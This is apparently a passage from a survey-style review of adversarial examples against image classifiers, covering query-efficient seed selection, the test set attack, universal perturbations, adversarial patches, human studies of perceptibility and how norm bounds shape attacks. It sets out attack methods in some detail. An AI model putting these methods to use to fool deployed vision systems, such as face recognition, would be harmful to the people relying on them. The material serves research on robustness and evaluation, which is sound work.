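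One experiment targeted a CIFAR-10 model with a strong defence, using a pool of 1,000 seeds. The two-phase attack needed 20.4 queries on average to obtain ten successes. An attacker who took the seeds in random order, working on each until the attack succeeded or reached the query limit, needed 24,054.

Most of this reduction in queries came from giving up quickly on difficult seeds. About 101 of the 1,000 seeds produced an example that fooled the target at the first attempt, so trying each seed once in random order would yield ten successes after roughly 100 queries. Suya and colleagues measured 100.8. This reduced the number of queries from about 24,000 to about 100, and predicting which seeds were weak and trying those first reduced it to about 20.

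The savings depend on how many successes the attacker wants. With 100 seeds from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the first success took 28 queries instead of about 15,000, but ten successes took almost 79,000 instead of about 286,000. Without the local models' examples, ordering the ImageNet seeds by the target's scores was no better than random order for finding the first success. An attacker without good local models may therefore gain much less from a large stock of seeds. Making fewer queries also lowers the risk of discovery. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that a defender who records past queries can recognise an attack in progress.

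### The test set attack

The simplest way to use a stock of ordinary inputs is to submit them unchanged and hope that the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence in their survey is vulnerable to it, because every one reports some errors on the test set. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) likewise describes misclassified clean images as adversarial examples "with zero perturbation". The attacker selects and supplies such an image for the purpose, but hasn't designed it in any strong sense.

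Defences can make this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences increased test error. In Hosseini and Poovendran's CIFAR-10 experiments, an undefended network classified 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, and a defended network by Madry and colleagues classified 87.3% correctly. By the formula above, ten random test images would produce at least one error 48% of the time in the undefended network and 74% in the defended one. The two networks have different architectures, so the defence may not be responsible for the whole gap.

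People already carry out something like this attack for fun. Not Hotdog is a smartphone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, and Gilmer and colleagues found Twitter users posting pictures it misclassified. Some showed ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and one showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and no access to the model's parameters.

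Gilmer and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims that a defence improves security despite increasing test error has to explain why the extra errors are acceptable. They argue that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack.

### Goodfellow's reply

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a section of his own, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. In ordinary machine learning, how often errors occur in use matters. In security, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it recurs reliably and whether other models share it. The fast gradient sign method, for example, turns each image into one particular altered image, and together these altered images have zero volume. Yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker knows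 exactly how to produce them.

Goodfellow therefore recommends weighing the two kinds of error by how often each will occur in use. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall error rate is

$$(1-p)\,e_{\text{clean}}+p\,e_{\text{attack}}$$

Suppose that a defence loses $\Delta_c$ in accuracy on clean inputs and gains $\Delta_a$ on attacked ones. It reduces the overall error rate only if

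$$p>\frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c+\Delta_a}$$

As an example, the paper reproduces a plot that it credits to Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Their defence trains a network on both clean and altered images, and penalises it for scoring the two versions of an image differently. On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 0.7% for an undefended model. According to the plot, the defence is worth using if attackers of the specified kind supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. If the plot uses those two accuracies, the threshold implies that the defence lost about two percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

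Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, soon challenged this accuracy figure by attacking the models that the defence's designers had released, with the same bound on the change. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the targeted wrong label for 98.6% of the images. The main difference was that Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps, while Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten in their ImageNet attacks. The designers acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The finding therefore applies to the released models and leaves the original figure without independent confirmation.

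With the new figure, the defence gains at most 0.6 points under attack, even if the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. If it still loses two points on clean images, the threshold rises from 7.1% to about 78%. Hardly any system receives such a high proportion of attacked images. Goodfellow's way of weighing the errors remains sound, but a threshold calculated from a weak attack can make a useless defence look worthwhile.

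The disagreement is easier to settle once we know where the attacker's inputs come from. Test error is a serious weakness when the attacker has many inputs and can keep trying, as the Not Hotdog users could. It matters much less when the attacker has one fixed object that the model normally classifies correctly. That attacker has to change the object, so Goodfellow's questions about which errors are easy to find become the relevant ones.

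### When almost every input is close to an error

Choosing among starting inputs is less useful if almost all of them are equally vulnerable. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, describes an artificial task in which this happens. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model must identify which sphere the point is on. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions. The correct answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so nobody has to judge whether a change to the input has altered it.

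The team trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. They then found errors by using the gradient to search only along the sphere, where the correct answer stays the same. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that some errors have to be close if the model makes any appreciable number of them. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that the model gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ its share of the sphere and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For any model that is right at least half the time, $d(E)$ is at most about

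$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. To keep errors as far as possible from the other points, one would gather them all in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the area must extend almost that far, and most points are then near its edge.

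In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. A model that makes 100,000 times fewer errors can therefore move them only a little more than twice as far away. Several networks of very different sizes came close to the limit.

In the networks the team examined, the distances also clustered tightly around their average. If the permitted change is somewhat larger than this average, nearly every random draw is vulnerable, and if it is somewhat smaller, almost none is. An attacker with many draws then has little advantage over one with a single draw. Real images seem to be different, since Suya and colleagues found that some seeds took much more effort to attack than others.

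The theorem may fail to carry over to real images for other reasons too. For MNIST, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but is 6.59 away from an image on average. The errors of an ordinary network with 0.7% test error were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors to be much further away without being fewer, and training on adversarial examples has already moved them part of the way.

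The theorem also does not make robustness impossible on the spheres, because a model that makes no errors has no errors near any input. A simpler network whose structure suited the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited data, but not with one million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also reports a method that uses the distances between training points to produce a robust classifier for the spheres.

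### Changes prepared for unseen inputs

Some attackers have to prepare a change before they know what it will be applied to. Someone who tampers with a camera, for instance, doesn't know what people will photograph with it. Under the standard rules the attacker sees $x$ and then picks a change to suit it. Here the attacker must pick one change $v$ for every $x$, which can never work better on average:

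$$\max_{\|v\|_p\le\varepsilon}\Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\ne y\big]\ \le\ \Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\ne y\ \text{for some } v \text{ with } \|v\|_p\le\varepsilon\big]$$

One might expect the restriction to make such attacks hopeless. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that it does not. They looked for a change $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\ne f(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

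Here $\xi$ limits the size of the change, and $1-\delta$ is the share of images whose label it must alter. Their algorithm works through a set of sample images. Whenever the current $v$ fails to alter an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$, and pulls the result back within the size limit. It repeats this until $v$ alters the labels of enough of the samples.

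The team computed $v$ from 10,000 ImageNet images for each of six networks and tested it on 50,000 others. $v$ could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding the same $v$ to every new image changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. These rates count any change of label, including the occasional correction of a mistake, so they are not quite error rates. For one network, a $v$ computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the label of more than 30% of the new images.

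The attacker may not need to know the network either. The change computed for one network, VGG-19, altered the label of at least 53% of images on each of the other five, though changes computed for some of the other networks transferred less well. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) notes that an attacker can compute the change in advance and then apply it to unseen images on the fly. Extra training on images with such changes helped only a little. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a new change against one retrained network, it altered the label of 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the retraining.

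They call the changes "quasi-imperceptible". The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that they say "quasi" because people can often just about see a distortion of 4%, roughly what a limit of 10 out of 255 allows.

A patch is another way to attack scenes the attacker has not seen, and it can be conspicuous. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a small picture that an attacker can print and place next to an object to make a classifier report, for example, a toaster. They optimised the picture over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles so that it would work without knowledge of the scene. Pixels inside the patch can take any value and the rest of the image is unchanged, which puts the change far outside the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball. Kannan and colleagues tested their defence only against changes inside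 such a ball, but they write that realistic attackers would probably use attacks such as the patch instead.

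## When people notice a change

Whether a change is imperceptible depends on who is looking, what they have to do and how they see the image. A faint pattern may escape someone who scrolls past a photograph on a phone but be obvious to someone who has the original open beside it on a large screen. The probability of detection $d(x,x')$, which defines an indistinguishable change, is therefore incomplete. Written in full, it is

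$$d(x,x';\,o,t,v)$$

where $o$ is the observer, $t$ the task and $v$ the viewing conditions. A paper that calls a change imperceptible should say for whom, in what task and under what conditions.

### Measuring detection

When people are asked whether they see a change, their answers depend partly on how willing they are to say yes. Two people with equally good eyesight will answer differently if one is more suspicious. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has a standard method for avoiding this problem, called two-alternative forced choice. On each trial, the observer sees two images, one of which contains the change, and must pick the changed one, guessing if necessary. Someone who detects nothing will be right half the time.

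As the change gets larger, the share of correct answers rises gradually from 50% towards 100%. The detection threshold is the size of change at which this share reaches a level the researcher chose in advance, often 75%. People can still detect changes below the threshold, but less reliably.

The sensitivity index $d'$ ("d prime", unrelated to the distance $d$) expresses the same performance on a scale that doesn't depend on the task. The usual model assumes that every image gives the observer an impression of having been altered, and that this impression varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A real alteration raises its average by $d'$. In forced choice the observer picks the image with the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the share of correct answers is

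$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For 75% correct, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.674$ and $d'\approx0.95$. A simpler model assumes that the observer either detects the change, with probability $d$, or guesses. Then $p=d+(1-d)/2$, and 75% correct means that the observer detects the change half the time. In both models, a change is indistinguishable only if people are right exactly 50% of the time.

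When people judge one image at a time, the researcher needs two rates: the share $H$ of altered images that people call altered, and the share $F$ of unaltered images that they also call altered. The sensitivity is then

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

A small user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text, shows why both rates matter. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at $\varepsilon=16$ (out of 255) and 27.4% at $\varepsilon=8$, and the paper concludes that 58% pass the human check at the larger setting. But $d'$ would be 0 if people also flagged 42% of the clean images, and about 1.4 if they flagged only 5%. The paper also reports lower accuracy on clean images at $\varepsilon=8$, so people made more false alarms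 and missed more alterations at that setting.

In a second test, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They believed half the images were clean, although all 40 were altered. They picked 84% of the images from the most visible attack and about 30% from each of the two least visible. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the four rates must average 50% however visible the changes are, so the test can rank the attacks by visibility but can't show that any of them goes unnoticed.

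Some studies let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) asks people to name the class of a heavily altered image and adds a "Cannot tell" button, because otherwise a lucky guess looks the same as real recognition. However, the button leaves each participant to decide how much evidence is enough for an answer, a problem that forced choice avoids.

### Viewing time, motivation and display

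Laboratory experiments can control viewing conditions precisely. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) seated people 61 cm from a screen in a dimmed room and showed them each image for about 63 milliseconds. They then showed ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each, a common way to cut short the brain's processing of an image. People made mistakes even on unaltered photographs. The altered images caused more mistakes, though people without a time limit could generally still name what they showed.

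Longer viewing doesn't always reduce the effect of altered images on people's answers. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), the effect was much the same at any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Neither experiment gives a detection threshold, because both measured which object people reported, not whether they noticed an alteration.

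Motivation can change the result in two ways. A guard who is punished for missing intruders will probably raise more alarms of both kinds, true and false, which need not change $d'$. A motivated observer may also look longer and actually see more. An unmotivated one may not look at all. If an observer guesses on a share $\lambda$ of forced-choice trials, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-\lambda)\,p+\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

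With $\lambda=0.2$, a true accuracy of 75% is measured as 70%, and the estimated $d'$ falls from 0.95 to 0.74, so careless participants make an attack look harder to notice than it is.

Whether people notice a change also depends on how the picture is displayed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every picture to 256 by 256 pixels without smoothing, so that all participants see it at the same magnification. Each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image becomes an 8 by 8 block, and a change that is obvious at this size might disappear in a thumbnail. Turning a picture upside down can also hide a change. In the Thatcher illusion, a face with inverted eyes and mouth looks grotesque upright, but the distortion is hard to see when the whole face is upside down. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) mentions this illusion and cites studies in which people missed substantial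 inconsistencies in lighting, shadows and reflections.

### With and without the original

The tasks differ most in whether the observer can see the starting input. Showing someone the original and altered images together tests whether the change is indistinguishable, while showing only the altered image tests whether it is non-suspicious. If an attacker repaints a white wall green in a photograph, an observer who sees only the altered image may suspect nothing, since green walls are not odd, but one who sees both images may notice the change immediately.

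Many papers call an attack "imperceptible" after testing only whether its images look unmodified when seen alone. People may still easily detect the change when they see such an image beside the original. Failing the test does show that the attack's images can be distinguished from the originals, provided the originals themselves look unmodified.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed work on "unrestricted" attacks, which here means attacks that alter an existing image without a norm bound. They found that many papers either don't evaluate image quality or use only automatic measures, with no human raters. In their judgement, the papers that do use human raters offer no statistically significant evidence and usually leave out basic safeguards such as attention checks.

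### SCOOTER's definition and participants

SCOOTER is a procedure for testing such attacks on people, with open-source software. Its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example has three conditions. People must give the altered image $x'$ the same label as the original $x$. The model must get $x'$ wrong after getting $x$ right. The third condition is Δ-imperceptibility:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

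Here $R$ is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, and $\Delta$ is a tolerance. Altered images satisfy the condition if people find them, on average, about as real as ordinary images from the same source. ImageNet pictures often have low resolution and odd lighting, so an altered picture can have the same flaws and still satisfy the condition. Participants rate images one at a time and may never see both versions of the same picture, so despite its name, Δ-imperceptibility is a graded form of the non-suspicious limit.

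Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online and screened them in several steps:

- Everyone had to read five test plates for colour blindness without a mistake.
- They then saw six pairs of unrelated images, one modified and one not, and had to identify the modified image in at least five.
- During the main task, six further items checked their attention. Three were badly corrupted images, and three were pictures with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

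For the first attack, 128 people accepted the invitation or started the process, and 74 gave usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour test despite declaring normal colour vision. Some of them were probably inattentive, since many failures came from not selecting "I don't see a digit" when there was none.

Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Across six experiments, one per attack, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings.

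The tolerance of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. The team simulated many smaller groups of participants and measured how much the average rating of real images varied between them. The largest range suggested that differences of up to 0.2 points were too small to matter in practice. This makes 0.2 a reasonable allowance for variation between groups of raters, but it doesn't measure how much suspicion a particular attacker could risk.

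### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. If they aren't, the averages may be equal, or the study may have been too small to find the difference. Suppose that real images score 0.5 points higher than altered ones in a small study, with a standard error of 0.4. The difference is not significant ($p\approx0.21$), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very obvious one. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that a change is imperceptible, and a study with very few participants is likely to produce one even when people can see the change.

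An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let $G$ be the average rating of real images minus that of altered images. SCOOTER uses two one-sided tests, whose starting assumptions are

$$G<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad G>0.2$$

The attack passes only if the data reject both. At the usual 5% level, this roughly means the 90% confidence interval for $G$ must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above would fail. A large study that found a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 would pass, even though the gap would be significant in an ordinary test. The analysis also uses a statistical model that accounts for different participants rating different images.

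### Six attacks that people noticed

All six attacks targeted the same image classifier, a ResNet-50 network trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. Three change colours. SemAdv, Hosseini and Poovendran's method, shifts an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness. cAdv recolours regions with a separate colourisation model, and NCF (Natural Color Fool) gives each region colours drawn from a realistic range. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

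| Attack | Success against the model | Rating of real images | Rating of altered images | Gap | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90% |
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61% |

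Every attack failed the equivalence test. Failing this test doesn't by itself prove that people see a difference, but the other evidence that they do is very strong. The $p$-value for the test against $G>0.2$ was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would give a value close to zero. Even the smallest gap, 1.11 points, is more than five times the tolerance, so a somewhat larger tolerance would not have changed the result.

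The attack that fooled the model most often was also the most visible, and the least successful was the least visible. The other four don't follow this pattern neatly, and Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model is not correlated with its imperceptibility. More sophisticated attacks weren't always harder to notice, either. SemAdv, the simplest method, had a smaller gap than three of the other five.

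ACA shows that noticing a change depends heavily on whether people can compare the image with its original. Its outputs are entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so anyone who saw both would tell them apart immediately. Yet when people saw each image alone, ACA had the second-smallest gap. The ACA and AdvPP experiments also made people doubt the real photographs, whose average ratings fell to 0.72 and 0.59. Participants in these two experiments took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others.

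These results probably overstate what an ordinary viewer would notice. The participants had read about common modifications and practised spotting them, and they saw 50 images altered by the same method, so they could learn what to look for. The target model's training may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes than a standard model would have required. The team suggests this is one reason the altered images looked worse than the examples in the attacks' original papers.

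A full human study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheaper first screen. Rating nearly 3,000 images cost about $5. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real images as real and most of the altered images from four attacks as modified. It did much worse on ACA and rated only 29% of AdvPP's images as modified, although people gave those images a negative average rating. Researchers could therefore skip the human study when GPT-4o rates most of an attack's images as modified, but they would still need one when it doesn't.

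### Altered faces

People who want to stop face-recognition systems from identifying their photographs online may want to alter the pictures without spoiling them. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tested four black-box attacks for this purpose. Online workers first saw one unaltered face and one strongly altered face, then judged ten faces one at a time as "altered", "not altered" or "can't tell". Eleven workers judged each face, and the majority answer counted. Each attack was tested with 110 workers and 100 faces, some of them unaltered.

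The results depended heavily on the attack and on $\varepsilon$, which limits the size of the change. The Square attack was easy to spot, with 71% of majority answers correct at $\varepsilon=12$ and 99% at $\varepsilon=18$. For the NES attack, the share rose from 47% at $\varepsilon=12$ to 64% at $\varepsilon=16$ and 82% at $\varepsilon=50$. The Bandits attack fooled the face-recognition system 99.8% of the time at $\varepsilon=20$, and only 54% of majority answers were correct.

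Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack always succeeded while escaping detection, which is true of their figures, though Bandits came close. They also treat results near 50% as random guessing, which is hard to establish with 100 faces. The 95% confidence interval for 54% runs from about 44% to 64%, so the workers may have been guessing or had some ability to spot the changes.

Taking the majority of eleven answers also overstates what a single viewer would notice. If each worker independently has a 60% chance of being right on every face, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. The majority result is useful if many people will inspect a photograph and compare their impressions.

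### A person inside the attack

Most attacks use a formula to keep the change small, and people judge the result afterwards, if at all. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, instead let a person guide the search. Their attacker looks for

$$\min_{x'}\ d_{\text{per}}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ne f(x)$$

where $d_{\text{per}}$ is the difference that a person perceives. Nobody has to put a number on this difference. The method only requires the person to say which images look closest to the original.

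In each round, an evolutionary search algorithm produces a set of altered images and blacks out any that the model still classifies the same way as the original. The person compares the rest with the original, without a time limit, and picks the closest. The algorithm then generates new images similar to the chosen ones. In one version, the person completed 180 rounds, choosing two images out of four each time. When the algorithm could change only the balance of colours, three rounds with 20 images each were enough.

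The approach would be unreliable if people disagreed about which images look closest. To check, the team asked 20 people to choose the five images that looked closest to each of ten originals, from up to 20 candidates per original. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's average by 0.73 choices out of five. Selections made by the $\ell_1$ norm differed by 1.18, a first indication that norms and people rank images differently.

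Even the closest available image may look clearly altered. The paper says its images look better than those made with the $\ell_1$ norm, but this is its three authors' impression, not a measured result.

The team also attacked handwritten-digit classifiers trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. Depending on the size of change used in training, their search succeeded on 47% to 83% of images, while the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 0% to 37%. The comparison favours their search because it did not have to stay within the $\ell_\infty$ bound. The team also counted any image that people could still read correctly as a success, so the results don't show whether people would notice the changes.

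### Influence without detection

A change can affect people's judgements even if they don't consciously notice it. A forced choice can reveal this, because people who feel they are guessing may still choose one option slightly more often than chance.

In their brief-viewing experiment, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images of, for example, cats and dogs, to which they had added patterns designed to make ten image classifiers mistake one for the other. The patterns changed no pixel value by more than 32 out of 255. To check that the effect did not come just from adding noise, they also showed images with the patterns flipped upside down, which kept the same amount of noise but hardly affected the classifiers. Participants saw one or more of three groups of images, giving 91 pairings of participant and group. In 61 of these, the participant was less accurate with the intended patterns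 than with the flipped ones.

In another condition, neither available answer was correct. People might see an airplane altered to resemble a dog and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance in all three groups of images.

The experiment doesn't show that unnoticed changes influence people, because Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the changes large enough to see. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) raises further doubts about an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. In that experiment, the altered images raised the average error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control. When a separate group viewed cats and dogs without a time limit, their error rate was still 13.5% for the altered images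 and 8.9% for the controls. Some of the effect may therefore arise because the pattern covers parts of the image that people need to see.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 out of 255, with no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and had to say which looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, and in each the choices leaned the way the networks predicted. Averaged over all sizes of change, the bias was between 3 and 7 percentage points. Even at a change of 2 it was reliable, but small, with a Cohen's $d$ (the average effect divided by how much it varies between participants) of about 0.2.

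The experiments have different weaknesses, which partly cancel out:

- In one, both images showed a cat, and one had been altered to look more like a cat to the networks. People may simply have picked the sharper picture.
- In another, the alternative was an image with a mirrored pattern. The image with the intended pattern looked more distorted, but a control experiment indicated that people did not base their choices on this.
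- In the third, the two images had patterns aimed at different objects, and people's choices changed with the object they had to look for. A general preference for one image can't explain this, but the question was strange. People might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

In this third experiment, people chose the image that the attack favoured on 52% of trials at the smallest change. A neural network that the attacker had not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. The effect on one person is therefore tiny, though it could matter to someone who shows altered images to millions. Participants were not asked directly whether they could see the changes, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the changes went unnoticed.

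Other researchers doubt that people and networks respond to the same things. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often tell which label a machine will give to an image made to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and available answers. Their objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' third experiment, in which both images were nearly identical versions of the same photograph.

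The largest effects come from networks trained on adversarial examples. Gaziv and colleagues used such networks to alter photographs, keeping each within an $\ell_2$ distance of 30 from the original. People saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

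Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as small because random noise of the same size leaves people's answers stable. However, a distance of 30 spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values would shift each by about 20 on a 0-to-255 scale, assuming that the distance was measured with pixel values from 0 to 1. People see a different animal, and anyone with the original would probably spot the difference at once. The experiment shows that a change with a fairly small norm can greatly alter what people see, so the original label may no longer be correct.

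These networks do not always see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

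The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and so exactly one of them agreed with each person. The average is therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. It is more informative that none of the four did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

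## Measuring the size of a change: norms and perceptual distances

An attack may try thousands of altered images before it finds one that works, and asking people whether they notice each change would be too slow. Researchers therefore usually measure the size of a change with a formula instead. The choice of formula matters because two common formulas can rank the same two changes in opposite orders.

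### Four norms and one moved edge

Let $\delta=x'-x$ be the change, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each of the $n$ pixel values. Most attacks measure it with an $\ell_p$ norm, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) defines, for any $p\ge1$, as

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

This formula covers the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms used earlier. As $p$ increases, the largest entry counts for more, and the norm approaches $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the changed values, isn't strictly a norm because doubling a change leaves the count the same, but it is still called one.

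In a 32-by-32 greyscale image that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, moving the vertical edge one pixel to the left turns 32 pixels from black to white. Changing all 1,024 pixels by 8/255 instead makes the black ones slightly lighter and the white ones slightly darker.

| Change | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge moved by one pixel | 32 | 32 | 5.66 | 1 |
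| Every pixel changed by 8/255 | 1,024 | 32.1 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The moved edge is 32 times smaller than the faint overall change in the $\ell_0$ norm, 32 times larger in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and almost the same size in the $\ell_1$ norm. Testing a defence only within the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 leaves out the moved edge, although Gilmer and colleagues point out that people would find a one-pixel shift of a whole image subtle. The single white dot in the last row has almost the same $\ell_2$ norm as the faint change to the whole picture.

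None of these norms depends on where the changed pixels are. An attacker who turned 32 randomly chosen black pixels white would get the same four values as for the moved edge, but would leave white specks scattered across the black half of the picture.

### Keeping an attack inside the ball

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step to the boundary of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the ball, moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one round is

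$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the ball. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. In each case this is the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of a given length in that norm.

The projection also depends on the norm. Take a change of $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$ to three pixel values:

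- With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.2, the attack cuts every entry to at most 0.2, which gives $(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$.
- With an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.3, it shrinks all entries by the same factor, which gives about $(0.25,\ 0.15,\ 0.05)$.
- With an $\ell_1$ bound of 0.5, it subtracts the same amount from every entry and stops at zero, which gives $(0.35,\ 0.15,\ 0)$.

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The $\ell_1$ projection removes small changes, which helps explain why $\ell_1$ attacks tend to concentrate on a few pixels. Instead of projecting, some attacks subtract a penalty for large changes from the quantity they maximise, much as the 2013 method did.

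An attack needs to project its changes back within the size limit during the search. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran an $\ell_1$ attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and also limited the change to any single value to 16/255. When they applied this limit only to the finished changes, the attack succeeded on 3.8% of images. When they applied it at every step, the attack succeeded on about 92%, because the search could move the lost change to other pixels.

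### The case for norm balls

The best argument for norm balls depends on the correct label staying the same throughout the ball. It doesn't require the norm to match human vision.

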